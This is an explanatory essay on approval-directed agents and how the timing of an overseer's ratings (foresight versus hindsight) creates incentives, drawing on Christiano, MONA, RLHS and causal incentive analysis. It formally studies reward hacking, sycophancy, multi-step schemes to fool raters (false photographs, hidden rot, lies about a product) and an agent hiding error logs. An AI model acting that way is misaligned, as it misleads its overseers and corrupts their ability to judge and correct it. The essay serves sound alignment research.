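# Hindsight approval and the return of outcome incentives in approval-directed agents

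## What approval-directed agents are, and when an overseer can rate them

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it expects a particular overseer to rate highest. The overseer may be one person, a team, or another AI system standing in for them. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals, and Arbital's *Approval directed agents* reproduces his essay in full. An overseer can rate an action in advance, based on a forecast of its results, or after seeing some of them. Christiano's essay allows both. When the overseer rates the action largely determines what the agent has reason to do.

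### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano explains the idea through a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a simple version, Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, he asks it what Hugh would answer if Hugh understood the situation, had a few hours to decide, and had to rate the action from 0 to 1. Because Arthur predicts these ratings, Hugh does not have to give any, and one Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs.

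A goal-directed agent starts with an outcome, such as money in an account, and takes whatever action it expects to produce that outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a related training method, gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose job is to make a profit by operating a computer, and which discovers that ransomware emails bring in money. A goal-directed agent would send the emails if it expected them to earn more than the alternatives. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would have to consider how Hugh, his overseer, would rate sending them, and Hugh would rate it very badly.

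Christiano claims several advantages for the design. An overseer who judges actions can start out simple and grow more capable alongside the agent, whereas one who judges outcomes needs, at least in principle, the ability to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Designers also lock in fewer of their early choices. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, while Arthur will adopt a new overseer or a new way of reasoning as soon as Hugh approves the change. Errors in the set-up also tend to have mundane effects. If an apathetic Hugh rates proposals after a glance, Arthur becomes a lazy worker and Hugh soon notices, unless he has approved actions that conceal the problem.

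The extent of this robustness is disputed. In a follow-up essay, also on Arbital, Christiano argues that an agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. In the comments, he reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety theorist, that a predictor might learn a false rule about people, such as that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, and do something irreversible because of it. Christiano thought this prediction would be so comically bad that an agent could recognize it as doubtful. Ryan Carey's objection on the same page is harder to answer. Carey granted that actions close to ordinary human behaviour might be safe even under a slightly wrong model, but an agent that searches for the single best-rated action does not stay close to ordinary behaviour, and the unusual action it finds may be terrible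 despite its high predicted rating.

Christiano concedes a version of this point in the 2014 essay. Hugh might rate some actions highly only because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes his ratings might find and take those actions. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not search for Hugh's blind spots unless Hugh approved of the search. He wrote that probably the most important follow-up question was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goals reappearing inside it.

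### The weaker of two abilities

Christiano acknowledges that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions are limited by the weaker of their two abilities. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. If Arthur sees that sacrificing his queen forces a win in fifteen moves, but Hugh would see only a lost queen even after reflection, Arthur won't make the sacrifice.

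Christiano's ways around the limit mostly make Hugh a better judge than he would be at the board. The hypothetical Hugh can think for much longer than any real game allows, and can rate much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. A program that makes billions of such choices a second, each backed by Hugh's careful judgement, could play far better than Hugh. Assistants, including earlier versions of Arthur, can also help him. Even so, the follow-up essay says the common drawback of all such agents is that they "only have as much foresight as the user", and adds that in some sense this is why they are robust.

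Go provides a real example. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who first thought it was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained on human forecasts would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, disputed the example when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, in 2025. He said the commentators found the move unusual but more or less understood it once it was played. He thought some opening moves that Go programs discovered were better examples, because people saw their merit only after playing out about ten moves.

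Lindner's point that people can recognize a good research proposal they could never have written may also apply to chess moves. So Arthur is limited by Hugh's ability to judge moves, which may be well above his ability to play. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's evaluations and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. This was only a proposal at the time of the interview.

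### Two moments for a rating

Suppose that Arthur looks after Hugh's house and the roof leaks above the bedroom. Hugh can rate a repair when Arthur proposes it, by reading the proposal and using what he knows about roofs to forecast whether the bedroom will stay dry. This is a foresight rating, or ex ante approval, which means the overseer rates the action on his own forecast before observing its consequences. If Arthur writes that a cheap patch will last twenty years, and Hugh cannot tell that it won't, the patch gets a high rating, which stays the same even if the roof leaks again.

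Hugh can also wait until spring, look at the bedroom ceiling, and rate the repair then. This is a hindsight rating, or ex post approval, which the overseer gives after observing some or all of the consequences. A patch that leaked in November now gets a low rating, whatever Arthur promised. Hugh can even reward a repair that he did not understand. In the autumn he might have rejected a new kind of membrane because he had never heard of it, but by spring he can rate it highly because it kept the rain out.

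Hugh sees the ceiling but not the rafters, so a coating that keeps water from staining the plaster while the wood above it rots earns the same spring rating as a sound roof. One feature of the scheme rewards both the coating and the membrane. It gives Arthur an outcome incentive, meaning a reward for changing later events, or the record of them, beyond what the overseer understood and endorsed in advance.

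Arthur acts before the rating arrives in either case, so its timing matters only because it changes what he has to predict. To predict a foresight rating, he needs to model Hugh's opinion of the plan. To predict a hindsight rating, he needs to forecast the winter, the state of the ceiling, and Hugh's reaction to it. His best action is then the one that leads to a ceiling Hugh likes. An agent that does this well is planning for outcomes, even though nobody gave it a goal.

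### Retroactive ratings in the original essay

The chess example in Christiano's essay depends on foresight rating, since a Hugh who could watch the game to its end would rate the queen sacrifice highly. But the essay also lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh may use in forming his rating, along with powerful computers and many assistants, so the proposal is not limited to foresight rating.

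Christiano also relies on hindsight when he describes how Arthur might learn approval from examples alone, the hardest case he considers. Arthur cannot ask questions in English. He keeps a probabilistic model of his observations and of the approval for each possible action at each time step. At every step he takes the action with the highest expected approval and records his next observation. Hugh may enter an approval value for any action at any step, including actions Arthur never took. Christiano notes that a clever enough Arthur eventually learns that approval for the present step refers to whatever Hugh will enter retroactively.

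Arthur seeks high ratings from Hugh, but Christiano claims that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because he simply takes the action that he expects Hugh to rate highest. Christiano contrasts him with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its total future reward and would therefore interfere with the source of the reward if it could.

Suppose a good dinner would put Hugh in a mood to add 0.3 to every rating he enters that evening, and that in any mood he rates mending the roof 0.1 above cooking. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives cooks dinner, because the 0.3 it gains from Hugh's mood outweighs the 0.1 it loses by not mending the roof. Arthur compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood, so he mends the roof, which Hugh rates higher in either mood.

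But that argument covers only influence that makes Hugh more generous across the board, from which Arthur gains nothing. Hugh enters his ratings after he has seen the ceiling, and Christiano doesn't tell him to disregard it. If Hugh rates the coating by the ceiling, a high rating is his approval of that action, and Arthur can choose the coating without manipulating anyone in Christiano's sense. Christiano adds that Arthur's prediction depends on predictions about Arthur's own behaviour, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. He called the scheme promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

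Christiano comes closest to the timing question when he asks how Hugh should choose his ratings. In his example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives.

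One fix is for Hugh to rate whether the choice was sensible given what Arthur knew beforehand, giving a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Another is to make the ratings reflect the value of the outcomes, with a very bad rating for a fall and a small penalty for needless caution. Suppose a safe crossing is rated 1, a needless detour 0.995 and a fall 0. Driving across still averages 0.99, as before, but the detour averages slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

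Christiano advises that Hugh should probably do both. The two remedies don't conflict in the bridge case, because both send Arthur the same way. They do conflict in the roof case, where the coating deserves a poor rating on the autumn's evidence and a good one on the spring's. The essay gives no rule for weighing the two, so it leaves open how much of the outcome Hugh should see before he rates.

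### Ratings as a training signal

Arthur reasons explicitly about Hugh. Developers of current systems mostly use ratings in a different way, as a signal for training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come after it. In situation $s_i$ it favours the action $a_i$ that maximizes

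$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways things might go. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people's judgements. People are too slow to judge everything a system does in training, so developers use a limited number of judgements to train a second model that predicts the rest. An early toolkit from OpenAI contains a reward predictor that learns which of an agent's possible actions a human would approve of, and a web page where people enter their feedback. This closely resembles the arrangement between Hugh and Arthur, and Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on RLHF. With a chatbot, the rater usually judges an answer on reading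 it, before anyone has acted on the advice, so the rating is a foresight rating of the advice's consequences.

Training can go wrong through reward hacking whatever the source of the ratings. In reward hacking, a system gets a high reward in a way that its designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking takes only one undesired action. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe because users rate that well. Arthur's false promise about the patch is another example. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that work together and would fail separately. Arthur might first persuade Hugh to judge repairs from photographs, and later send him a photograph of the neighbour's roof. Lindner told Filan that he worries more about multi-step hacks, because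 a longer sequence gives a system more ways to trick the overseer and can lead it into situations that people no longer understand.

Myopic training is meant to prevent these longer schemes by crediting each action only with its own rating, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the formula above. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the suggestion about photographs with the excellent rating that the false photograph brings in later. Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training with an overseer who rates each step partly by forecasting how useful it will be, and call the result Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They cite Christiano's essay as a similar conceptual target. They note that the method does not help against single-step hacks.

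Myopic training removes later rewards from an agent's training signal, and a hindsight rating can put them back. If Hugh rates the suggestion about photographs only after he has seen the handsome picture of a roof, his rating of that step reflects what came after it. Farquhar and colleagues describe one extreme, in which the overseer lets the whole episode play out, observes the final reward, and computes the approval for each step from it exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Their method is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no benefit. At the other extreme, the overseer rates each step from a forecast and never sees the outcome. Lindner described the cases in between as a spectrum in how much the approval depends on real outcomes. How much outcome information turns a maximizer of approval into an optimizer of long-run results?

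## What foresight and hindsight ratings reward, in theory

An overseer who rates an action in advance averages the values of the outcomes he thinks possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If Hugh gives a cheap patch an 80% chance of keeping the bedroom dry, and values a dry bedroom at 1 and a wet one at 0, his foresight rating is 0.8. Arthur can raise the rating by finding a better patch or by making Hugh more confident in the same one, and the second usually takes less work.

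### A forecast the agent can influence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, formalize this for a person who consults a chatbot and then acts on what they heard. The conversation ends at time $k$. After that the world passes through states $s_t$ while the person takes actions $a_t^H$, and the person's utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t^H;\theta^H)$$

Here $\theta^H$ represents the person's preferences, which the chatbot does not know at first, and $N$ is a number of steps large enough for the consequences to occur. The reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ have their usual reinforcement learning meanings.

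Let $EU(s_k,z_k^H)$ be the average utility that follows if the world is in state $s_k$ when the conversation ends and the person is in mental state $z_k^H$, which includes their beliefs and perhaps also their mood. Leaving out the preferences, which are the same throughout, the foresight value of the conversation is

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z_k^H)=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim b_k^H(\cdot\mid z_k^H)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k^H)\big]$$

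where $b_k^H$ is the person's belief about the state of the world. That belief depends on $z_k^H$, and $z_k^H$ depends on what the chatbot has just told them. The hindsight value takes the state of the world from a different source:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z_k^H)=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z_k^W)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k^H)\big]$$

$P^W$ is the belief of a world model, which predicts how events unfold, and $z_k^W$ is that model's internal state. Liang and colleagues call this the "AI-expected" hindsight value because it averages over simulated outcomes rather than ones people have to experience. The person's mental state still appears inside $EU$ because the chatbot's advice affects what the person does next, and the rating should reflect that.

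Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and no set in the shop has it. On a simplified version of the scale that Liang and colleagues use, a suitable set at the best price is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and an unsuitable set is worth −1. A chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K, and the shopper, now 90% sure of it, buys the set. The foresight value of the lie is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot had told the truth, the shopper would have bought nothing, so the lie has a higher foresight value than the truth, which is worth 0. The world model includes the fact that the set lacks 8K, so the hindsight value of the lie is −1, lower than the 0 for telling the truth.

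### What the correction depends on

Liang and colleagues say that hindsight decouples the rating from predictions the chatbot may have compromised. This holds only if the world model's internal state doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. When the world model is a language model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, the simulated television might have 8K resolution just because the chatbot said it did.

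The world model does not have to be accurate. Liang and colleagues point out that its mistakes are independent of the chatbot's output, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. But the chatbot can still benefit from a mistake it did not cause. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks, recommending that brand earns high ratings, and training will reinforce the recommendation even though nobody intended it.

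The formulas also score states of the world directly, using preferences that the conversation doesn't change. A real shopper rates what they notice at home, and the conversation can affect how they interpret it. If a chatbot had persuaded them that a flickering picture is a sign of a good screen, their hindsight rating would be higher too.

The overseer must also wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if per-step rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, a comparison of two chatbots based on $N$ steps of hindsight differs from the true difference in utility by at most

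$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible utility is 10. The comparison can be off by up to about 3.1 after ten steps of hindsight, and by less than 0.05 after fifty. The result extends to a noisy rater who prefers the better of two sequences of events with a probability that grows with the difference between them. With enough hindsight, this rater's choices come arbitrarily close to those of a rater who sees the whole future. Ordinary RLHF is the case $N=0$, where the rater sees none of the future.

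The guarantee applies to the sequences the rater observes. A rater with unlimited hindsight over a doctored sequence would still prefer it, and the proof does not address agents that can doctor sequences.

### Why a myopic agent still learns to pursue results

A hindsight rating can restore the later rewards that myopic training removes. Averaging the ratings over what follows an action shows how completely those rewards are restored.

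Let $G$ be the score Hugh gives to what he sees after the winter, and suppose he uses $G$ as his rating for each thing Arthur did in the autumn. Training makes an action more likely when its rating is high on average, so for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ the quantity that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G\mid s_i,a_i\big]$$

This is the expected long-run score of the action. If Hugh's score is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards, the expected score is the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes.

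This can happen without Arthur planning it. Suppose that during training he seals the chimney on a hundred houses and ninety ceilings stay dry, while on another hundred he spreads tar and sixty stay dry. The average ratings are 0.9 and 0.6, so training favours sealing the chimney even if neither Arthur nor Hugh could explain why it works better. If Arthur also tries the stain-blocking coating on a hundred houses and all the ceilings look clean, its average is 1.0. Training on average ratings can therefore favour both good repairs that Hugh would never have thought of and tricks that he would never have allowed.

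Schemes with several steps appear in a similar way, because the average for an early action depends on what Arthur does afterwards. Once he has learned to send flattering photographs, the earlier step of persuading Hugh to judge repairs by photograph also begins to earn high averages. In problems small enough to calculate exactly, a textbook method for finding the best long-run policy is to choose the action with the best average, recompute the averages for the improved behaviour, and repeat until nothing changes.

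This push towards results covers only what happens before the overseer's last rating. If Hugh rates in spring and never again, a patch that fails the next autumn does not lower Arthur's rating. This is in tension with Liang and colleagues' proof. A longer wait makes the hindsight rating a better measure of the shopper's utility, but it also lengthens the chain of events that an agent can arrange to its benefit.

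### Two separate switches

Designers therefore choose both what the rating depends on and whether earlier actions get credit for later ratings. The word "myopic" tends to blur these two choices.

Suppose that in autumn Arthur can either suggest that Hugh judge repairs from photographs or invite him up the ladder in spring. Hugh's foresight ratings are 0.4 for the suggestion and 0.6 for the invitation. In spring, Hugh would rate a false photograph 1.0 and a visit to an ordinary, sound repair 0.7. His hindsight rating of the autumn step equals his spring rating of the roof. With these made-up numbers and no discounting, the autumn step receives the following credit.

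| | Credit from its own rating only | Credit from the spring rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresight rating** | photographs 0.4, visit 0.6 | photographs 1.4, visit 1.3 |
| **Hindsight rating** | photographs 1.0, visit 0.7 | photographs 2.0, visit 1.4 |

Arthur invites Hugh up the ladder only in the top left cell, which combines myopic training with foresight ratings. Myopic training with hindsight ratings leads to the photographs, as does ordinary training with foresight ratings.

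The flow of credit is less fundamental than it looks, because a designer can cancel it. Take any rating $M(s,a)$ and define a new reward

$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}M(s',a')\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, and nothing is subtracted at the last step. An agent that maximizes the long-run total of $R$ then behaves exactly like a myopic agent that maximizes $M$. In the example, the suggestion about photographs now earns 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 in the autumn and the false photograph earns 1.0 in spring, for a total of 0.4. The invitation earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and then 0.7, for a total of 0.6. The invitation wins again, by the same margin as under myopic training, because any later rating that an action makes available has been charged to it in advance. No such adjustment removes outcome information from $M$ itself. If Hugh sets $M$ after seeing the photograph, the equivalent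 reward favours the photographs too.

### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues aim for the top left cell. Their method, MONA, divides the reward for a step into two parts and trains the agent to maximize their sum:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is the reward the task gives at that step. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All the foresight in the agent's training is supposed to come from $r^A$, so the agent learns long plans only where the overseer can see how they help.

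An overseer may put any amount of effort into $r^A$, even an entire research project on a single step, as long as he does not use the actual result of the agent's action. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer decides. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely. The formula for foresight value implies the same, since an explanation can directly change the rater's beliefs.

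Short-sighted training can still produce an agent that performs well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the expected value of the best possible continuation, the agent that maximizes $r^I+r^A$ one step at a time is optimal over the whole task. If $r^A$ is instead the expected value of having an expert take over after this step, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, and it can do better, unlike an agent that only imitates the expert.

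The optimality result holds for whatever reward the task gives, including a flawed one. If the task rewards an unstained ceiling, an overseer who forecast the ceiling perfectly and rated on that basis would approve the coating in the autumn. Hugh guards against this by judging the method while he forecasts. He marks the proposal down because he notices that the wood will rot, or because he can't see why anyone would coat a ceiling to fix a roof. A foresight rating offers much less protection if it only predicts the score than if it includes his judgement of the method.

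### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyze formally which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. Nodes represent variables, and arrows show which variables directly affect which others. One node is the agent's decision and at least one is its utility. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

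In one of their examples, a system chooses posts to show a user and earns clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly. They also affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. To find out whether the system has reason to change the user's opinions, imagine that the user sees the post the system would normally choose but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the opinions are a tool for getting clicks. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Formally, the agent has one on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

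$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is its utility if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it while everything else stayed as it was. Side effects do not count. Arthur's hammering may wake the neighbours every time he mends the roof, but their waking adds nothing to his rating, so he has no control incentive on their sleep.

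Applying the idea does not require knowing the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result for intention. An agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a path, and any diagram with such a path allows a case in which the agent's utility depends entirely on that outcome.

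Posts can change a user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks. Everitt and colleagues remove this influence on the reward by basing it on predicted clicks, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The model must predict what the user would have clicked before reading the earlier posts, or the changed opinions will still affect the reward. Liang and colleagues need their world model to be independent of the chatbot for much the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues treat the modified recommender as a special case of their method, with $r^A$ but no $r^I$.

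Theorem 3.1 in their paper applies the criterion to training. When a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it has a control incentive on the resulting state, which the theorem's diagram labels $s_i$, and on the two rewards $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end.

The proof follows the arrows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward $r_j$ counts towards the agent's utility, and the path

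$$a_i\rightarrow s_i\rightarrow s_{i+1}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow s_j\rightarrow r_j$$

passes through every state on the way. In MONA's diagram only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count as utility for $a_i$. The later states exist and the action still affects them, but no arrow leads from them back to anything the agent is paid for at step $i$.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that $r_i^A$ is still on the list, so the agent has reason to influence the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results from the action. The false claim about the television does this, and the theorem does not rule it out.

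The same method applies to hindsight approval, where Hugh sets $r_i^A$ only after looking at a later state $s_j$. The diagram gains an arrow from $s_j$ to $r_i^A$, which creates a path from $a_i$ through every state up to $s_j$ and on to the approval. By the criterion, the agent can have a control incentive on all of those states. If Hugh looks at a photograph of the roof, the photograph is also on the path, so the agent can have a control incentive on it too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out any approval that depends on directly observing the consequences of an action. In one of their experiments, reward hacking returned when they broke this rule.

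A theorem about incentives does not settle how a trained system will behave. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes a reason for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee its absence. A system might bring habits from earlier training, or reason toward a long plan during a task, a risk they credit to Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training. It might also carry out the first half of a scheme by accident. If Hugh happened to like photographs and rated the suggestion 0.65, Arthur would make the suggestion without considering what would happen in spring, and in spring he would find that the false photograph earned a high reward.

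Looking further ahead does not always raise the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that considers one step gets the best possible total, 91, and an agent that considers two steps gets −91. The one-step agent is lucky that the attractive first move is also good in the long run. Farquhar and colleagues think that stumbling on a harmful scheme by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. This seems right, but it is an unproven judgement about how common such accidents are.

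### Three actions and one weight

In the diagrams, an outcome incentive becomes possible as soon as a single arrow runs from the result to the rating. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strengths of incentives, so the diagrams do not show whether this one will outweigh the agent's others. That comparison requires numbers, and the ones below are invented.

Arthur can make an ordinary sound repair and describe it accurately, fit the patch with its false promise, or apply the coating that hides the rot. Hugh's rating mixes his forecast with the result he later sees, giving the result an outcome weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

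$$\text{rating}=(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{foresight}+\lambda\cdot\text{recorded outcome}$$

| Action | Foresight rating | Recorded outcome | True value | Rating at weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | $0.7$ |
| Over-promising patch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $0.9-0.7\lambda$ |
| Record-altering coating | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | $0.5+0.5\lambda$ |

At $\lambda=0$ Hugh relies on his forecast alone, and the patch rates highest, at 0.9. As the weight grows, the leaks in the patch count for more, and its rating falls below the honest repair's when $0.9-0.7\lambda<0.7$, or $\lambda>2/7$ (about 0.29). The coating's rating rises with the weight because the ceiling looks perfect, and it passes the honest repair's when $0.5+0.5\lambda>0.7$, or $\lambda>0.4$. So Arthur makes an honest repair only if Hugh sets the weight between about 0.29 and 0.4. Above 0.4 he coats the ceiling,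 so at $\lambda=1$ Hugh ends up with a roof worth 0, compared with 0.2 if he had used no hindsight.

If the coating's foresight rating rises from 0.5 to 0.6, perhaps because Arthur describes it a little more attractively, its combined rating becomes $0.6+0.4\lambda$. The coating then beats the honest repair above $\lambda=0.25$, and the patch still beats the honest repair below $\lambda=0.29$. A bad action therefore wins at every weight, the patch below about 0.27 and the coating above it. The honest repair already loses at every weight once the coating's foresight rating reaches 0.58, an increase of 0.08 in Hugh's opinion of one proposal.

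It helps to measure each rating against the true value. Call the foresight rating minus the true value the forecast error, and the recorded outcome minus the true value the recording error. Then

$$\text{rating}=\text{true value}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{forecast error}+\lambda\cdot\text{recording error}$$

The patch has a forecast error of 0.7 and no recording error. The coating has a forecast error of 0.5 and a recording error of 1.0. Changing $\lambda$ shifts weight between the two kinds of error but removes neither. Liang and colleagues are mainly concerned with the forecast error, and Farquhar and colleagues with what an agent can do to outcomes and their records over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to keep foresight ratings and reduce the remaining single-step problem by other means, such as giving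 raters better help. For this approach to work, the help has to shrink the forecast errors, because at $\lambda=0$ nothing else keeps Hugh from favoring the patch.

This example depends mostly on the assumption that the coating is recorded as a perfect outcome even though it is worthless. If Hugh could see the rafters, the coating's recorded outcome would be 0, its rating would be $0.5-0.5\lambda$, and the honest repair would get the highest rating at every weight above 0.29, including pure hindsight. The same would be true if his inspection sometimes failed, as long as it failed less than 70% of the time. If the coating fooled him with probability $p$ and he recorded 0 otherwise, its average recorded outcome would be $p$, and the honest repair would still get the highest rating at every weight above 0.29 for any $p$ below 0.7.

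Better judgement in advance helps less at high weights. If Hugh recognized the coating for what it was and gave it a foresight rating of 0, the coating's overall rating would equal $\lambda$. The honest repair would then win up to a weight of 0.7, a much wider range than before. It would still lose at higher weights, because the rating would then depend mostly on the recorded outcome and little on Hugh's objection.

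Some of the other assumptions make the scheme look better than it is. Hugh's forecasts stay fixed from one year to the next, so he never comes to favor coatings after seeing a run of clean ceilings. Each option takes a single action, so myopic training would not change the table. Arthur also has only three options. Adding a fourth can narrow the range of weights at which the honest repair wins but never widen it, because the honest repair must beat every rival. An agent that searches through thousands of actions is likely to find some with a larger forecast error than the patch, and others with a better forecast than the coating and an equally clean record.

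## What happens in theory when raters see only part of the outcome

The coating in the three-action example earned its high rating because Hugh could see the ceiling but not the rafters. Most overseers also see only part of the outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but not the pages behind it, and someone who asks an agent to install software sees at most a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a system learns from RLHF when its raters have only a partial view. These raters judge finished work, so the agent gains nothing from false promises, but it can still gain from what the raters don't see.

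### The return a rater infers

The agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}=s_0,\dots,s_T$, whose true worth to the rater is the return $G(\vec{s})=\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t)$. The true value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return. The rater doesn't see the states. Each state produces an observation, and several states may produce the same one. From the sequence of observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, the rater forms a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind it. The rater then values the work at its average return under that belief:

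$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})=\mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\big[G(\vec{s}')\big]$$

In RLHF the rater compares two sequences, and Lang and colleagues assume that the rater prefers $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{u}$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{u}))\big)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the sequence that looks better. Given enough comparisons, a developer can undo $\sigma$ and recover the difference in apparent return between any two sequences. If raters saw everything, this would recover $G$ itself, up to a constant that has no effect on which policy is best. Standard RLHF assumes that they do. When they don't, the same procedure recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, and training maximizes its average:

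$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\sim P^{\pi}}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big]$$

Here $P^\pi$ is the distribution of sequences that the policy produces. The result requires each state to always produce the same observation. The modeled rater also chooses more consistently than real people do, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

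### A calculation with an empty log

A small invented case shows how far apart $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ can be. An agent has to install a program, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. An honest policy succeeds 60% of the time and prints either a success message or an error, so the rater judges it at 0.6, which is correct. A second policy succeeds only 50% of the time. It also prints a message when it succeeds, but it discards its error messages, so a failure leaves an empty log. Many programs print nothing when all is well, and the rater gives an empty log a 0.7 chance of success. The rater therefore judges the second policy at

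$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.7=0.85$$

although it is worth 0.5. Training on these ratings replaces the honest policy with the worse one. It would do so whenever the rater gave an empty log more than a 0.2 chance of success.

Hiding errors also weakens the agent's incentive to succeed. Ten more successes in every hundred attempts raise the honest policy's rating by 0.1 but the hiding policy's by only 0.03, because each failure already gets 0.7 under the hiding policy. An agent that did nothing and left an empty log every time would also get 0.7, which is higher than the honest policy's rating.

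### Two errors and a theorem

Lang and colleagues measure the gap between appearance and value in each direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(\vec{s})=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})-G(\vec{s})\big),\qquad E^-(\vec{s})=\max\big(0,\,G(\vec{s})-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big)$$

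A bar marks the average over everything a policy does. The hiding policy has $\overline{E}^+=0.5\times0.7=0.35$, which is the whole difference between 0.85 and 0.5. The honest policy has no error of either kind.

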